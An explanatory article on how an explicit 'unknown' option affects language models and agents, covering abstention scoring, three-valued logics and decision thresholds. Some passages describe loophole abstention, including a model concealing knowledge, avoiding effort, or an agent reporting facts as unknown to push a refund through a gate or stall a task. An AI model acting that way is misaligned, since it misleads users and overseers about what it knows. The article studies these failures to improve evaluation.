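# When an explicit "unknown" option makes AI agents more honest, and when it becomes a loophole

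## What an "unknown" option is and what honest use of it means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer a question whether or not it has a good answer. One remedy is an *unknown option*, an answer or action named in the prompt, the task or the scoring rule that lets the model decline to settle the question. Examples are "unknown", "I don't know" and "cannot be determined". For an AI agent, a model that also takes actions such as running programs or editing files, the option may be to stop and report that the task is impossible. *Abstention* is the broader term for any choice not to answer or act, whether or not anyone offered that choice. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats hedges and half-answers as partial forms of it.

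People add an "unknown" option hoping that the system will choose it when it lacks the answer, instead of inventing one. But "unknown" is very easy to write, and the word alone gives a reader almost nothing to check.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.4-nano the same logic puzzle twice. The puzzle came from FLD, a collection of machine-generated deduction problems, and asked whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of odd-sounding facts. When the only choices were True and False, the model combined five facts and correctly answered True. An eccentric has two properties that make it "an adventure", and anyone who is an adventure "entrenches meningoencephalitis". If the eccentric does that, a greenbottle "is a thirstiness", and if the greenbottle is a thirstiness, Kendra is presidential. When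 Unknown was added to the choices, the model found the last of these facts, noted that no fact states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, and answered Unknown.

What happened the second time? Perhaps the model searched and missed the proof, in which case "unknown" was a fair report of where it stood. Perhaps it stopped searching because it had somewhere to stop. Ling and colleagues then took the option away and asked again, and the model found a different proof and said True. But their follow-up also told it to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and asserted that reasoning could settle the matter. So the rerun shows that the answer was within reach given a push, which is a weaker finding than that the model had the answer and withheld it. (The model ran on a partner company's own machines, where, by the paper's account, performance differs a good deal from the public version.)

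### Three meanings of one word

Some questions are *undetermined*, meaning that the given facts do not settle them for anyone. In an example from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), the question "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is undetermined because more than one film has that title, but specifying the 2006 film makes it answerable. In a logic puzzle like the one about Kendra, "unknown" can be the correct answer when it means that the premises prove neither the statement nor its negation. The statement itself is still either true or false, unlike in three-valued logics, where "unknown" is a third truth value.

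Other questions are merely *unknown to the model*, meaning that they have a settled answer that this particular model cannot reliably reach. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. "I don't know" would have been a true statement about DeepSeek-V3's knowledge, but it would not have meant that the question had no answer.

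A model may also decline on policy grounds, for example when asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, even if it could answer correctly. Refusals of harmful requests have their own large literature and are not the subject here, though their wording is often similar to that of "unknown" answers.

Wen and colleagues put all of this into one formula. A system designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1 for how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1, and in between the designer decides how to combine them. This is a sensible way to build a product, but someone reading the output sees only a refusal and can't tell what caused it.

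The distinction between undetermined and unknown to the model goes by several names. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts "model-agnostic" unknowns, which no human knows either, with "model-specific" ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that the probability a model assigns to its own answer helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but that spotting an unanswerable question requires a different signal. The two categories can be hard to separate. Itai and colleagues use the question of who wrote *Starlight Reverie* as their example of a gap in the model's knowledge, but the novel does not exist, so no model could know its author.

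In another puzzle from Ling and colleagues, the right answer depends on how "either … or" is read. The premises establish that Jack is human and include the statement that he is "either a human or a phone". The question is whether he is an iPhone. If "either … or" rules out being both, he is not, which matches the answer of False given in FOLIO, the human-written dataset that contains the puzzle. If the phrase allows both, the premises leave the matter open and "unknown" is right. GPT-5.4-nano chose the uncertain option. Ling and colleagues count this as a false abstention because, they argue, the model's written reasoning had already refuted the hypothesis. But the reasoning seems to establish only that the premises do not force Jack to be an iPhone, which is also true when the answer is "unknown".

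In one test, two models often answered "unknown" to problems that had a definite answer. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, gave 204 FOLIO problems to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an instruction to use "unknown" only when the premises meant a statement could be either true or false. The reported percentages work out to 117 "unknown" labels from GPT-5.2, 56 of them on problems with a definite answer, and 154 from Claude, 98 of them on such problems. A reader who took the label at face value would have been right about half the time with GPT-5.2 and just over a third of the time with Claude. The prompt left no room for written reasoning, so neither result is the best these models can do.

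Asking a model why it chose "unknown" helps only somewhat. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models choose between an answer, "Data Uncertain" (undetermined) and "Model Uncertain" (unknown to the model). They scored each label by F1, a percentage that combines how many of the relevant cases a model catches with how often it is right when it uses the label. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for undetermined questions and 29 for its own gaps. On reasoning problems, one large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for its own gaps, and its counterpart built for extended reasoning scored 0. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning teaches models to presume that a solution exists, so that they attribute their failures to the question. The distinction matters because a user should clarify an ambiguous question but send a hard one to a search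 engine or a better model. However, the scoring automatically counts an answerable question as a model's failure if the model abstains, so a model that could have solved the problem but wrote "Model Uncertain" to avoid the work would get full credit.

### Honest use and loophole use

*Honest use* of the "unknown" option means choosing it because the facts leave the question open, or because the model's chance of being right is too low given how bad a mistake would be. *Loophole use* means choosing it for any other reason. Neither term assumes anything about what goes on in a model's mind. A model that picks "unknown" only because it is listed is making loophole use of the option, even though no deceit is involved.

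Honesty in this sense is also separate from accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as a disposition to make claims in proportion to their actual justification. It notes that a system can lack this disposition even if it is right most of the time, or have it despite occasional errors.

There are at least four routes to loophole use:

- The option's mere presence can attract the choice, even on questions that the model answers correctly when the option is gone.
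- Its payoff can attract the choice, where training has made abstaining so safe a bet that the model declines questions it would very probably get right.
- Abstaining avoids effort, since "unknown" ends a long deduction early, which is one reading of the Kendra transcript.
- The option can conceal knowledge, where a model has the answer and declines so as not to reveal that it has it.

The routes can overlap, and one transcript is seldom enough to tell them apart, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments that keep the questions the same and change one thing, such as the wording or the reward.

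### Counting abstentions

Two measures describe most of what an abstaining system does: *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct (Wen and colleagues call this reliable accuracy). Error counts are misleading without coverage, because a system can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions.

Suppose two systems would each get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if they had to answer them all. The first can identify many of the questions it would get wrong, and it abstains on 30 of them. The second abstains on 75 questions at random.

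| | Knows its limits | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (coverage) | 70 | 25 |
| Right answers | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Selective accuracy | 86% | 60% |
| Abstentions it would have got right | 0 of 30 | 45 of 75 |

Both systems make ten errors. A safety report that listed only errors would rank them equal, and would rank a system that answered "unknown" to everything (*blanket abstention*) above both, because it makes none. The random system's selective accuracy is exactly the 60% it would have scored without the option, so its abstentions carry no information. Random abstention would not be justified even if the system had judged that it had the same 60% chance of being right on every question. It should then have answered all of them or none, depending on the penalty for a mistake.

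The last row of the table is the most informative and the hardest to obtain. It requires *forced answers*, the answers the model gives to the same questions when it is not allowed to abstain.

Scores that combine abstentions with answers can hide how often a model abstains. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes a small model, trained on the outputs of a larger one, that seemed to have become 20 points better at following a supplied text. But it answered only 60% of the questions that the text settled, while the reference model answered 99%. Counting only answered questions, the gain was under 5 points, and overall accuracy had dropped by a third.

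*Over-abstention* is abstaining when the stated stakes and the model's real chance of being right favour answering. The opposite fault is answering when they favour abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this unwarranted guessing and trace part of it to tests that score only accuracy. Much of the literature measures over-abstention more loosely. Itai and colleagues use the fraction of answerable questions on which the model abstains, as does one of the formulas that Wen and colleagues collect. "Answerable" here means that somebody can answer the question, so the figure rises both when a model truthfully reports a gap in its knowledge and when it abstains despite knowing the answer.

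The survey's two standard scores have a related problem when a question has a settled answer that the model doesn't know. If the model answers wrongly, abstention recall counts a missed abstention. If it abstains, abstention precision counts a mistaken abstention, so either response lowers one of the scores.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. About 70% of the answers a calibrated system gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is valuable but not enough for good abstention. A system that assigned 60% confidence to each of the 100 questions above would be perfectly calibrated, but those scores would give it no basis for choosing which questions to skip.

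### Where the behaviour comes from

Language models first learn to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers then shape their behaviour in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model to imitate example responses to questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is *verifiable* when a program can check the response, for example by comparing it with a known solution to a mathematics problem.

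Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each teach a model to abstain. Wen and colleagues describe a fine-tuning dataset that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know", and a reinforcement-learning reward that is higher for abstaining than for answering wrongly. They also report findings that this kind of fine-tuning makes models abstain too often.

A checker can confirm a date or a sum, but it cannot determine from the answer "unknown" whether the model could have produced the date. Ling and colleagues argue that abstaining on an impossible question and abstaining on a merely difficult one therefore look identical in training and receive the same approval.

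### A test for honest use

We should judge all the evidence by whether models abstain according to their real chance of being right and the stated stakes. Kalai and colleagues call this pattern behavioral calibration. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, turns it into checks that don't require access to the model's beliefs. The prompt states a threshold, and answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it. If the model's beliefs stay the same as the threshold rises, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) must not rise, and it must never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

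Moon ran these checks on 12 versions of four small open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, one version made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify on 40% of the questions. These models have only three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how the best models behave. But they do show that a model can abstain on nine questions in ten while hardly responding to the threshold.

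Honest use requires passing both of Moon's checks, but Moon stresses that passing them is not enough. A model that abstained on every question at every threshold would pass both, and only forcing it to answer would show how much it knew but hadn't said.

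## Logic: how an unknown value passes through reasoning

An agent's "unknown" is often an input to a rule rather than its final answer. For example, a shop's refund agent may have to check a receipt, a date and a manager's note before it pays, and one of these may be missing. Logicians have several systems for reasoning about such cases, all of which add a third value to true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* dates two of them, Stephen Kleene's and Dmitry Bochvar's, to 1938. Kleene wanted to describe computations that may fail to return a result, and Bochvar wanted to handle paradoxes such as "this sentence is false".

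### Three sets of tables

In *strong Kleene logic*, a statement can be true or false even when one of its parts is unknown. "False and unknown" is false because one false part makes an "and" statement false, and "true or unknown" is true because one true part makes an "or" statement true. If the values are ordered false, unknown, true, "and" takes the lower value of its two parts and "or" takes the higher.

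*Weak Kleene logic*, which has the same truth tables as Bochvar's, is much stricter. A compound statement is undefined if any part of it is undefined, whatever the values of the other parts.

The computer scientist John McCarthy devised a version of three-valued logic in which order matters, because it evaluates a condition from left to right, as many programming languages do. If the left part determines the result, evaluation stops there. It also stops there if the left part is unknown, and the whole condition is then unknown.

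"Not" works the same way in all three systems: it swaps true and false and leaves unknown alone. Where no part is unknown, all three agree with ordinary logic. The remaining entries are these:

| | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene (Bochvar) | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| false and unknown | false | unknown | false |
| unknown and false | false | unknown | unknown |
| true or unknown | true | unknown | true |
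| unknown or true | true | unknown | unknown |
| true and unknown (either order) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| false or unknown (either order) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown and/or unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Suppose the refund agent pays if (the receipt is valid AND the purchase was within 30 days) OR a manager approved. The customer bought the item 12 days ago and a manager approved the refund, but the receipt photo is unreadable.

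In strong Kleene logic, the bracket is "unknown and true", which is unknown. The whole rule is then "unknown or true", which is true, so the agent pays. In weak Kleene logic, the unreadable receipt makes the bracket unknown, which makes the whole rule unknown despite the manager's approval. McCarthy's logic also gives unknown, but only because the receipt comes first. If the programmer had written "a manager approved OR (…)", evaluation would have stopped at the approval and the agent would have paid. Two programmers could therefore code the same policy in ways that give the same customer different answers.

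Strong Kleene logic gives the right result here, since the refund is due whether or not the receipt is valid. In *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice*, Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues (2026) match this logic and two others to different kinds of failure. Strong Kleene fits independent checks, where one failed check does not block the others. Bochvar's logic, also called weak Kleene, fits a system in which any local fault makes the whole system fail. McCarthy's fits a program that an error stops partway through. If the receipt were unreadable because the agent had opened the wrong customer's file, the date and the approval would be suspect too, so weak Kleene would be the safer choice.

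Aldini and colleagues also propose a new "or" for systems that run several branches at once. When one branch is true and the other hits an error, the result may be either true or unknown, depending on which branch the system happens to follow. This accurately describes some software, but an agent built this way could make a payment on one run and stall on another, given the same facts.

In some systems, the third value means only that the result is not known yet. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) applies strong Kleene logic to behaviour trees, which control a machine by arranging its tasks in a branching plan. A running task has the value unknown until it succeeds or fails. Waiting resolves this kind of unknown, but not the kind caused by the unreadable photo.

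### When every possibility gives the same answer

Strong Kleene logic still misses some conclusions. Suppose the shop refunds unopened goods to the customer's card and opened goods as store credit, and the agent has no record of whether this customer opened the box. The customer is due a refund either way, because they either opened it or did not. But if "opened" is unknown, so is "not opened", and in strong Kleene logic "unknown or unknown" is unknown. An agent using this logic therefore could not conclude that a refund is due.

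The *law of excluded middle* is the principle that "p or not p" is always true. *Supervaluation* restores this law by filling in the missing facts in every possible way and applying ordinary logic to each completion. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, a paper on the automatic analysis of programs, presents supervaluation as a procedure: return true if the statement is true in every completion, false if it is false in every completion, and otherwise unknown. For the refund, the two completions are opened and unopened, and "a refund is due" is true in both.

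An "unknown" from supervaluation is also more informative than one from strong Kleene logic. According to the same paper, when supervaluation leaves a question open, any sound method using the same facts must leave it open too. Its "unknown" therefore means that the facts don't settle the answer, whereas strong Kleene logic can return "unknown" even when they do.

Checking every completion can take a lot of work, because 20 missing yes-or-no facts can be filled in more than a million ways. A program can avoid listing them all if it has a decision procedure, a method guaranteed to determine whether a formula always holds, but some logics have no such procedure.

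Supervaluation also gives up truth tables. Let p and q be unrelated unknown facts. Then "p or not p" is true and "p or q" is unknown, although both join two unknowns with "or", so no table for "or" could produce both results. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) describes the truth values as holistic, meaning that the values of a statement's parts don't always determine the value of the whole. An agent that stores only the labels of its earlier conclusions, and not their content, therefore can't apply supervaluation to them.

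*Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013) argues that excluded middle doesn't need restoring, because it should fail when a statement contains a term that refers to nothing. The paper discusses an objection to three-valued logic by the computer scientists David Gries and Fred Schneider, who want to keep the law, which the paper considers too much to ask. They also show that the third value upsets ordinary algebra. If "unknown is equivalent to unknown" counts as true, as they insist it should, then regrouping a chain of equivalences can turn false into true. They would instead guard each risky expression, replacing "y/y = 1", which is meaningless when y is 0, with "if y is not 0, then y/y = 1".

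Each position seems right about a different kind of gap. A box whose history nobody recorded was either opened or not, so excluded middle should hold and supervaluation is appropriate. But if the customer never bought anything, "the purchase was within 30 days" refers to a purchase that doesn't exist, and filling in a date would invent one. A guard ("if there was a purchase…") or an undefined value is better in that case. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) argues similarly for weak Kleene logic, treating its third value as a lack of determination rather than missing information about something already settled.

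### Acting on a final "unknown"

None of these systems specifies what an agent should do when the whole rule comes out unknown. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has rules for this case. It marks a missing entry as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives unknown. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) uses strong Kleene tables to model how SQL combines these results. How SQL treats a final unknown depends on where the condition appears.

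A WHERE filter selects only the table rows for which its condition is true. Suppose someone lists the orders delivered within 30 days and then the orders not delivered within 30 days. An order with no delivery date appears in neither list, so the two totals add up to less than the actual number of orders.

A CHECK constraint tests data before a database stores it and rejects the data only if the condition is false. If the condition requires a number to be below zero, equal to zero and above zero at once, every number fails, but a missing value passes because the condition evaluates to unknown.

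Aref, Libkin and Martens argue in *Time to Move on* (2026) that a logic that needs "two different conflations" to work is bound to cause programming errors. They would drop both the third value and missing entries, and they say two-valued logic can express just as much. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) finds that the two logics return the same results for many queries. One benefit Aref and colleagues cite is that a condition and its negation would together return every row. But if the order with no delivery date stays in the table, it must appear in one of the two lists, and a reader of that list will take the date as settled when it is still missing.

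In 1990 E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind such databases, proposed two separate markers for missing entries. One was for an entry that applies but is missing, like the box nobody recorded, and the other was for an entry that is missing because it doesn't apply, like the purchase that never happened. The proposal would have required four truth values, and it never caught on.

### What an agent gains by withholding a fact

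Whether "unknown" is a loophole depends on which of these two treatments is used. Suppose an agent supplies the facts and can report any of them as unknown, and a separate gate applies the rule.

In all three sets of tables, an entry that involves an unknown is true or false only if the result would be the same whether the unknown turned out to be true or false. This holds at each step of any rule built from "and", "or" and "not", so hiding a fact can turn true or false into unknown but can never turn false into true. An agent therefore can't get through a gate that requires *true* by hiding facts, but it can get through one that accepts anything *not false*. Hiding facts can also cause a gate that requires *true* to block something it should have allowed.

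The table applies this to the refund rule. In the first case, the receipt is invalid, the purchase was in time and the manager said no, so the correct result is false. In the second, all three facts are true, so the result is true.

| Fact withheld | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refund not due:* receipt | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *Refund not due:* date | false | unknown | false |
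| *Refund not due:* manager's decision | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *Refund due:* receipt | true | unknown | unknown |
| *Refund due:* date | true | unknown | unknown |
| *Refund due:* manager's decision | true | unknown | true |

If the gate approves payment unless the rule evaluates to false, an agent that wants the payment to go through can succeed under any of the three logics by reporting the invalid receipt as unreadable. Under weak Kleene, it can report any fact in the rule as unknown, but under strong Kleene and McCarthy it must choose one that affects the result.

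That trick fails if the gate pays only when the rule is true, but an agent that would rather not do the task can still stall it by leaving a value unknown. This is easiest under weak Kleene logic, where a single unknown blocks the refund even for a customer who has two separate grounds for it. Under strong Kleene logic, that customer still gets the refund because the other ground is enough to make the rule true. A customer with only one ground has no such protection. Without the manager's approval, for example, hiding either the receipt or the date would stall the payment.

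The guarantee above covers only rules that keep an unknown value unknown. The rule "pay if the file shows no earlier refund" evaluates to true when the record is missing, so hiding an earlier refund gets the payment through a true-only gate.

An agent that hid the receipt and an agent that truly couldn't read it give the gate the same input. No truth table can separate the two cases, so a designer using logic alone can only choose which mistake is less harmful. For an irreversible payment, that usually means requiring the value to be true and accepting that some tasks will stall.

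### Turning "maybe" into a question

A system can ask for a missing fact instead of acting on an unknown or halting, as some of the agents in later experiments do. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for questions about official rules, such as who qualifies for a disaster loan. A language model breaks the policy into yes-or-no questions and joins them into a formula. A second, smaller model compares each question with what the user has said and marks it true, false or maybe. The program then evaluates the formula with strong Kleene tables. It answers "yes" if the result is true and "no" if it is false, and asks a follow-up question if it is maybe.

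To choose the question, the program discards every part of the formula that already has a definite value and asks about the first basic fact left. Under the refund rule, a purchase made 50 days ago would make the bracketed part false, so the program would skip the receipt and ask only about the manager. The unknown result would therefore lead to one relevant question, and the user's answer would settle whether the refund is allowed.

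The tables are the dependable part of this system. In a test on 193 hand-annotated policies, Llama 3 70B produced an equivalent formula about 92% of the time when given the yes-or-no questions, but the best models did so only about 40% to 45% of the time when they also had to write the questions. On ShARC, a collection of dialogues about government policies, the full system chose the right kind of reply 79.0% of the time on the development set and 70.2% on the test set. The best competing system, trained on thousands of examples, scored 80.5% and 77.9%.

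Some of the lost points seem undeserved. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of the system's errors and judged that 36% could count as correct. In many of these, the reference answer depended on a fact that the user had never stated. In one group of questions about a tax exemption for goods sold to charity, the system lost the point every time it asked whether the buyer was an eligible charity, because the reference answer was based on the buyer being one. A model trained to score well on such data would learn to stop asking about missing facts.

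### Letting a language model supply the truth values

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) let a language model judge basic claims and leave the deductions to a logic program. They ask the model separately whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. A claim counts as true if the model can verify but not refute it, and false if it can refute but not verify it. If the model can do neither, there is a gap in its knowledge, and if it does both, it has contradicted itself. The system abstains in both cases but records which one occurred.

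They tested six models on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, half of them with wrong answers. Compared with simply asking whether each answer was true, the two-question method raised the F1 score on the pairs it judged by about 6 points on average, while coverage fell by about 46 points. A rough calculation suggests that the models probably abstained on pairs they could not judge well anyway. On SimpleQA, one of the benchmarks, the larger models scored 0.66 on all pairs with the single question and 0.74 with the two-question method, which judged 58% of the pairs. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, and the single question would have done equally well on that 58%, its score on the rest would have been about 0.55, little better than chance.

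The reasons for abstaining differed by model family. In one SimpleQA test, GPT models contradicted themselves on 59% of claims and almost never reported a gap, while Claude models contradicted themselves on about 20% and reported a gap on 30%. A single "unknown" label would have hidden this difference. Contradictions can also be useful. In a medication-safety demonstration, the system flagged 92 contradictions, including a derived claim that opioids are not addictive, and kept reasoning about everything else.

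The design also allowed a third reply to each question, "undefined", but it never occurred in the experiments because the prompts told the models to end with one of two fixed phrases, such as "verified" or "cannot verify", and they always did. The absence of "undefined" replies therefore doesn't show how often the models had no view.

### How well models handle three answers

Even a small neural network can learn the tables. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) trained a network of 2.75 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest models in Moon's test. Each problem adds two numbers, compares the sum with a third, checks whether the sum belongs to a set, and joins the two results with a connective such as "and". Any input may be missing. The network learned all 39 entries of the strong Kleene tables with over 99% accuracy on each, in all five training runs. A Transformer, the type of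 network behind most language models, did so as well.

Li also trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal state at each stage. They could tell whether an input was missing with 80% accuracy after the first stage and at least 90% after that, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer. They could read the final verdict reliably only at the last stage, where accuracy rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. This is partly due to the design, because the network receives the connective only at that stage. Still, the network represented missing inputs separately from its verdict, and it would need that kind of signal to answer "unknown" honestly.

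Language models have more trouble because they must first work out what the premises imply. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 logic puzzles in plain English, with equal numbers of true, false and unknown conclusions. They checked the labels with a theorem prover. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort 97.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort 80.0%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off 60.3%.

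Most of the errors were wrong answers of "unknown". GPT-5.4 labelled 87.7% of the false conclusions "unknown" with reasoning off, but only 5.7% with high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 30.0%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning also got 92% of the truly unknown cases right, so it would look impressive if only those cases were checked. Because the three kinds of puzzle are equally common, we can calculate that its "unknown" answers were correct about 45% of the time, compared with 94% with high effort. Most of these "unknown" answers came from a short search.

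Zheng and colleagues suggest that false conclusions are affected most because models tend to reason forward from the premises towards the conclusion, which works if the conclusion is true. To show that a conclusion is false, they have to find a contradiction, and when they find neither a proof nor a contradiction they often answer "unknown". In one puzzle, the premises ruled out any unstriped, web-footed animal that builds nests, but GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote that they didn't and answered "unknown". Sentence form may also contribute, because the generator builds true conclusions as "if … then" statements and false ones as lists of conditions that must all hold.

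A model can also make the opposite mistake and give a definite answer when it should answer "unknown". One puzzle included the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and asked whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises leave this open, but DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode recalled that Mersenne numbers are odd, which the puzzle had not stated, and answered "true".

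QMFOL always offers "unknown", so it can't show whether having the option caused some of these answers. Testing that requires experiments that add and remove the option. Researchers can still check an "unknown" answer without knowing the right label by asking the model about the statement's negation. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and vice versa; if a statement is unknown, so is its negation. A model that answers "unknown" to a statement and "true" to its negation has therefore implied that the statement is false.

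Huang and colleagues, whose FOLIO test found so many unwarranted unknowns, turned this into a repair procedure:

1. Ask about the statement and its negation separately. Accept the answers if they fit together and at least one is definite.
2. Where an answer is "unknown", ask again, and require the model to name the missing premise if it still says "unknown".
3. If only one side is now definite, infer the other from it. If both are still unknown, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises prove the statement, and do they prove its negation? Accept a definite result only if exactly one answer is yes.
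4. If the two sides give definite answers that conflict, ask the model to choose between them.

The first step must require a definite answer. Answering "unknown" on both sides is consistent, so an agent that always answers "unknown" would otherwise pass this check, as it passes Moon's.

On the 204 FOLIO problems, the procedure raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%, using more than four model calls per problem. For Claude, the percentages work out to 52 correct answers on the 135 problems with a definite answer, up from 30. But it also gave a definite answer to 21 of the 69 truly unknown problems, up from 13. GPT-5.2 gained nine correct answers on definite problems and lost none on unknown ones. Huang and colleagues did not compare the procedure with asking the original question the same number of times and taking the most common answer,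 so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

They had also tried a prompt that discouraged "unknown" on every problem. The prompt did not reliably reduce its use, and it sometimes led to wrong answers on problems that really were undetermined.

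## Decision theory: when saying "unknown" is the better choice

Logic can show that a rule's result is unknown, but whether an agent should then stop or take its best guess depends on how bad a mistake would be. Consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". A system with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) points on average if it answers. Answering beats abstaining when this average is above zero, which happens when p is above the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ).

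| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A system that is 80% sure should answer at the first three penalties and abstain at the fourth.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition machines that may reject an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and c to a rejection. The machine should then reject whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. If c is 0.25, that threshold is 0.75, which corresponds to a penalty of 3.

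They consider only values of c below 0.5. On a true-or-false question, a higher c would make the "unknown" option useless, because the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right. Similarly, deducting a quarter point for a wrong answer on a five-choice question gives a threshold of 0.2, which even a blind guess meets.

The system only needs to know whether p is above the threshold. If c is 0.2, the choice is the same whether the best answer has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this by training one classifier to output yes only when the probability of yes is above 80% and another to output no only when it is below 20%, and abstaining when neither gives an answer. The drawback is that a reader can learn from an abstention only that the system's confidence was below the threshold.

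### Paying for abstention instead of penalising errors

A test can also give partial credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering is worth p and abstaining is worth t, so the system should answer when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that this is the penalty rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves a right answer at 1, moves an abstention to 0 and moves a wrong answer to −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. Three-quarters credit for abstaining thus sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. (Their 2025 preprint misprints that penalty as 2.)

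If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one −W and an abstention A, answering is better than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than (A + W)/(R + W).

### Why accuracy-only scoring favours guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so λ and the threshold are both 0. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero and no worse when p is zero.

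Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader always marks abstentions wrong, at least one guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little information the system has. They assume a finite number of possible responses, at least one of which the grader will mark right. The probabilities the system assigns to each response being right must then add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know".

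The proof doesn't apply to undetermined questions whose answer key says "unknown", because accuracy scoring rewards that answer like any other correct one.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA without telling the models about any penalty. The last two rows below show the models' scores with penalties applied.

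| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| Declined | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini is more accurate, but the other model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would score higher than either.

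GPT-5-mini also took the test with an instruction to guess when unsure. It then declined only 1.5% of the questions, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Abstaining on those questions as a group was therefore better at any threshold above about 0.1, which is good evidence that the model had used the "unknown" option honestly.

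Accuracy scoring can also discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer was penalized by one point.

### When the stakes vary

A single penalty for wrong answers is rarely right for every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If the penalties were 1 and 99, the confidence thresholds for answering would be 0.5 and 0.99, so a system that was 90% sure of each answer should answer the first question and decline the second. Someone who saw its confidence and choices but not the penalties might think it inconsistent.

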